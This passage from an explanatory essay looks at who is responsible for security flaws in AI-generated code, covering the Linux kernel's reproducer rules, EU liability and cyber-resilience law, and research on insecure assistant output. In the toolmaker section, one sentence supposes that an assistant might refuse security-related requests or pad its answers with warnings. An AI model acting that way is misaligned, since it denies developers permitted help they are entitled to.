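The Linux kernel documentation says these steps are needed because many unverified reports are invalid, and maintainers waste too much time on them and on untested fixes. Suppose 12 people each spend five minutes generating a bug report, and a maintainer needs half an hour to rule out each one. Their one hour of work creates six hours of checking for a maintainer who may not have wanted the reports. If every submitter has to supply a working reproducer, most of the false reports should never arrive, and the maintainer can confirm a real one much faster.

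The policy also recommends writing the fix in the same session that found the bug, because the model's earlier reasoning is still available. That may well produce better fixes, but a wrong diagnosis would carry over too. Konstantinou and colleagues saw a similar problem when models wrote tests in the same conversation as faulty code. A reproducer helps because it shows whether the bug happens, regardless of the model's diagnosis.

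A reproducer is less useful for new features. When a contributor adds a feature with a missing access check, there is no known bug to reproduce, so the maintainer must still read the code and think of the attack. Maintainers often know their project better than anyone else, so they are well placed to spot such a flaw, but they lack time and cannot control how much code other people generate.

### What European law requires of sellers

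The European Union adopted two relevant laws in 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most software and connected devices that businesses supply on the EU market. It places the main duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving negligence.

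The duties begin at different times. These are the dates in the texts as adopted in 2024:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | EU countries must have national laws in place, and the new liability rules cover products that reach the market after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers must meet the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including its rules on secure design |

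On that timetable, the reporting duty is the only one of these duties that already applies to sellers in the first week of December 2026. It covers products that were on the market before the duty began. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The duty starts when the manufacturer learns of the attacks, so it doesn't require anyone to find the flaw first.

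The requirements that begin in December 2027 come closer to assigning responsibility for validation. A manufacturer will have to assess its product's risks, design it accordingly, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must also test the product regularly and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

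Neither law makes an exception for code that an AI wrote. A company that sells a banking app containing the faulty Java client is the manufacturer of that app whether an employee typed the code, a contractor supplied it or an assistant generated it. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to take care in choosing third-party components, and lawyers could argue about whether generated code counts as one. The answer may make little difference to the seller, because the whole product has to meet the requirements either way.

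The laws don't cover every flaw. The shop that shows customers each other's invoices would probably fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act if it built the website only to sell its own goods, because it isn't supplying software as a product. A company that sold the same code to shops as a program to install would generally be covered. The shop's customers would also have difficulty claiming under the liability directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. If an attacker used a flaw in an app to wipe someone's family photos, that person could have a claim. A privacy violation alone wouldn't be enough, nor would a purely financial loss such as money stolen from a bank account. The victims might have rights under other laws, including data protection law.

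Sellers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. It would be little help to a company whose developer had never heard of server-name checks, because the check has been in public documentation for years.

Neither a seller nor a toolmaker can use its terms and conditions to avoid liability to an injured person under the directive. But the person would first need a claim against the toolmaker. A coding assistant is software and can itself be a defective product. It is much less clear whether its maker is also the manufacturer of the code it generates for someone else's app. The victim is more likely to claim from the seller, which would then try to recover the money from the toolmaker. The limits in the toolmaker's contract would matter again then.

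Both laws exclude open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer maintainer generally has none of these duties. A company that builds the volunteer's code into a commercial product does have them. From December 2027, it will also have to report any vulnerability it finds in a component to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has made. This could help maintainers or just give them more reports to read.

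### Who could actually find the flaw?

The law mostly settles who pays or reports, not who can prevent the flaw. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ji, Jun and colleagues argue that the burden "should not rest solely on individual users". They want AI developers, organisations that produce code at scale, policymakers and industry leaders to share it.

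Ji and colleagues base part of their case on incentives. Developers of AI models often measured progress with tests of whether code works, such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. A company that competes on such scores has a reason to put security second in training, though security benchmarks have become more common since 2024. Ji and colleagues also gave five models prompts that were likely to produce insecure code, and almost half of the snippets contained bugs. This supports their view that users receive a lot of flawed code, but it doesn't show whether sharing responsibility would reduce the flaws.

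There is a good argument for holding the developer responsible. For example, a developer who asks an assistant for an invoice page knows that the invoices are private, what would happen if they leaked and who will use the site, while the assistant has only the request. The developer also decides whether to release the code. If developers could blame the assistant, those who never read its output would be better protected than those who read it and missed something. A named person who has to answer for the code also has a reason to reject it or ask for help.

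This argument is strongest for flaws that developers need to know the application to spot. It is weaker for flaws that take security knowledge to spot, such as the missing server-name check in every freelancer's code in the Copilot experiment. Knowing the application isn't always enough either, since most of the engineers who worked on the profile page missed its flaw. Developers are also short of time, and many admit that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand.

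Training and better habits might close some of this gap. In *Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper led from the University of Regensburg, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues advise everyone who uses an assistant to learn its limits, keep up with new threats and write prompts with security in mind. Their example is a file-upload function from ChatGPT that works but lets users save files outside the intended folder, overwrite other people's files and upload malicious programs. A developer who knew about these dangers could have asked for protection against each one.

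But general awareness of risk is a poor substitute for knowing about a particular attack. Glas and colleagues recognise that inexperienced developers may skip security checks because they don't know what to look for. Naiakshina and colleagues found that even a specific warning can fail. Glas and colleagues also say that many organisations have no formal process for the risks of AI tools and haven't made clear who should review or audit the code, a problem that individuals can't solve.

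The case for giving toolmakers more responsibility is that they can change the code millions of people receive, while a developer who learns about the server-name check fixes one program. Toolmakers could, for example, have the assistant review its own code for security before the developer sees it, which would have fixed some of the security flaws that Mousavi and colleagues found in their experiment. They can also test their models on thousands of tasks to learn which protections the models tend to leave out, which no individual user has the means to do.

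Toolmakers' responsibility has limits too. More checking costs money and produces false alarms, and a company that had to pay for every flaw might refuse security-related requests or fill its answers with warnings. Developers also change generated code. Most importantly, the toolmaker doesn't know the shop's rules, although before writing the page its agent could ask who is allowed to open an invoice.

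An employer decides how much time developers have to check generated code. When agents multiply the number of pull requests, only the employer can provide enough time for careful review, by moving deadlines or hiring. It also chooses the tools, pays for training and gains from the extra output. Some measures take little effort, such as adding a sentence about security to the assignment, which made a large difference in the password experiment by Yardim and colleagues.

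Such a sentence works only if someone on the team, or the assistant, knows what it involves. Managers may know less about security than the developers they supervise, and a small firm may not be able to afford a specialist. Ji and colleagues expect larger, better-resourced organisations to have an advantage for this reason.

How well each party could do the job therefore depends on the flaw.

| Party | Java client with no server-name check | Invoice page with no ownership check |
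|---|---|---|
| Developer | Could add three lines, but often doesn't know they are needed | Knows the invoices are private, but may not think to try another customer's number |
| Toolmaker | Can learn about the flaw once and correct it for every user | Doesn't know the rule, but can have the assistant ask |
| Employer | Can pay for a specialist or a suitable test | Can put the rule in the assignment and allow time to test it |

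There is a case for making toolmakers much more responsible for protections that nearly every program of a certain kind needs. For rules specific to one business, the developer and employer have to do most of the work, because someone must state the rule before anyone can check it. The toolmakers' contracts make the customer responsible for both kinds of flaw.

A freelancer who writes and sells an app alone acts as developer, employer and manufacturer. The freelancer can state the app's rules and decide when to release it, but has no colleague who might notice a missing name check. If the freelancer doesn't know to look for the check, and the assistant neither adds it nor warns about it unprompted, the flaw is likely to reach customers.
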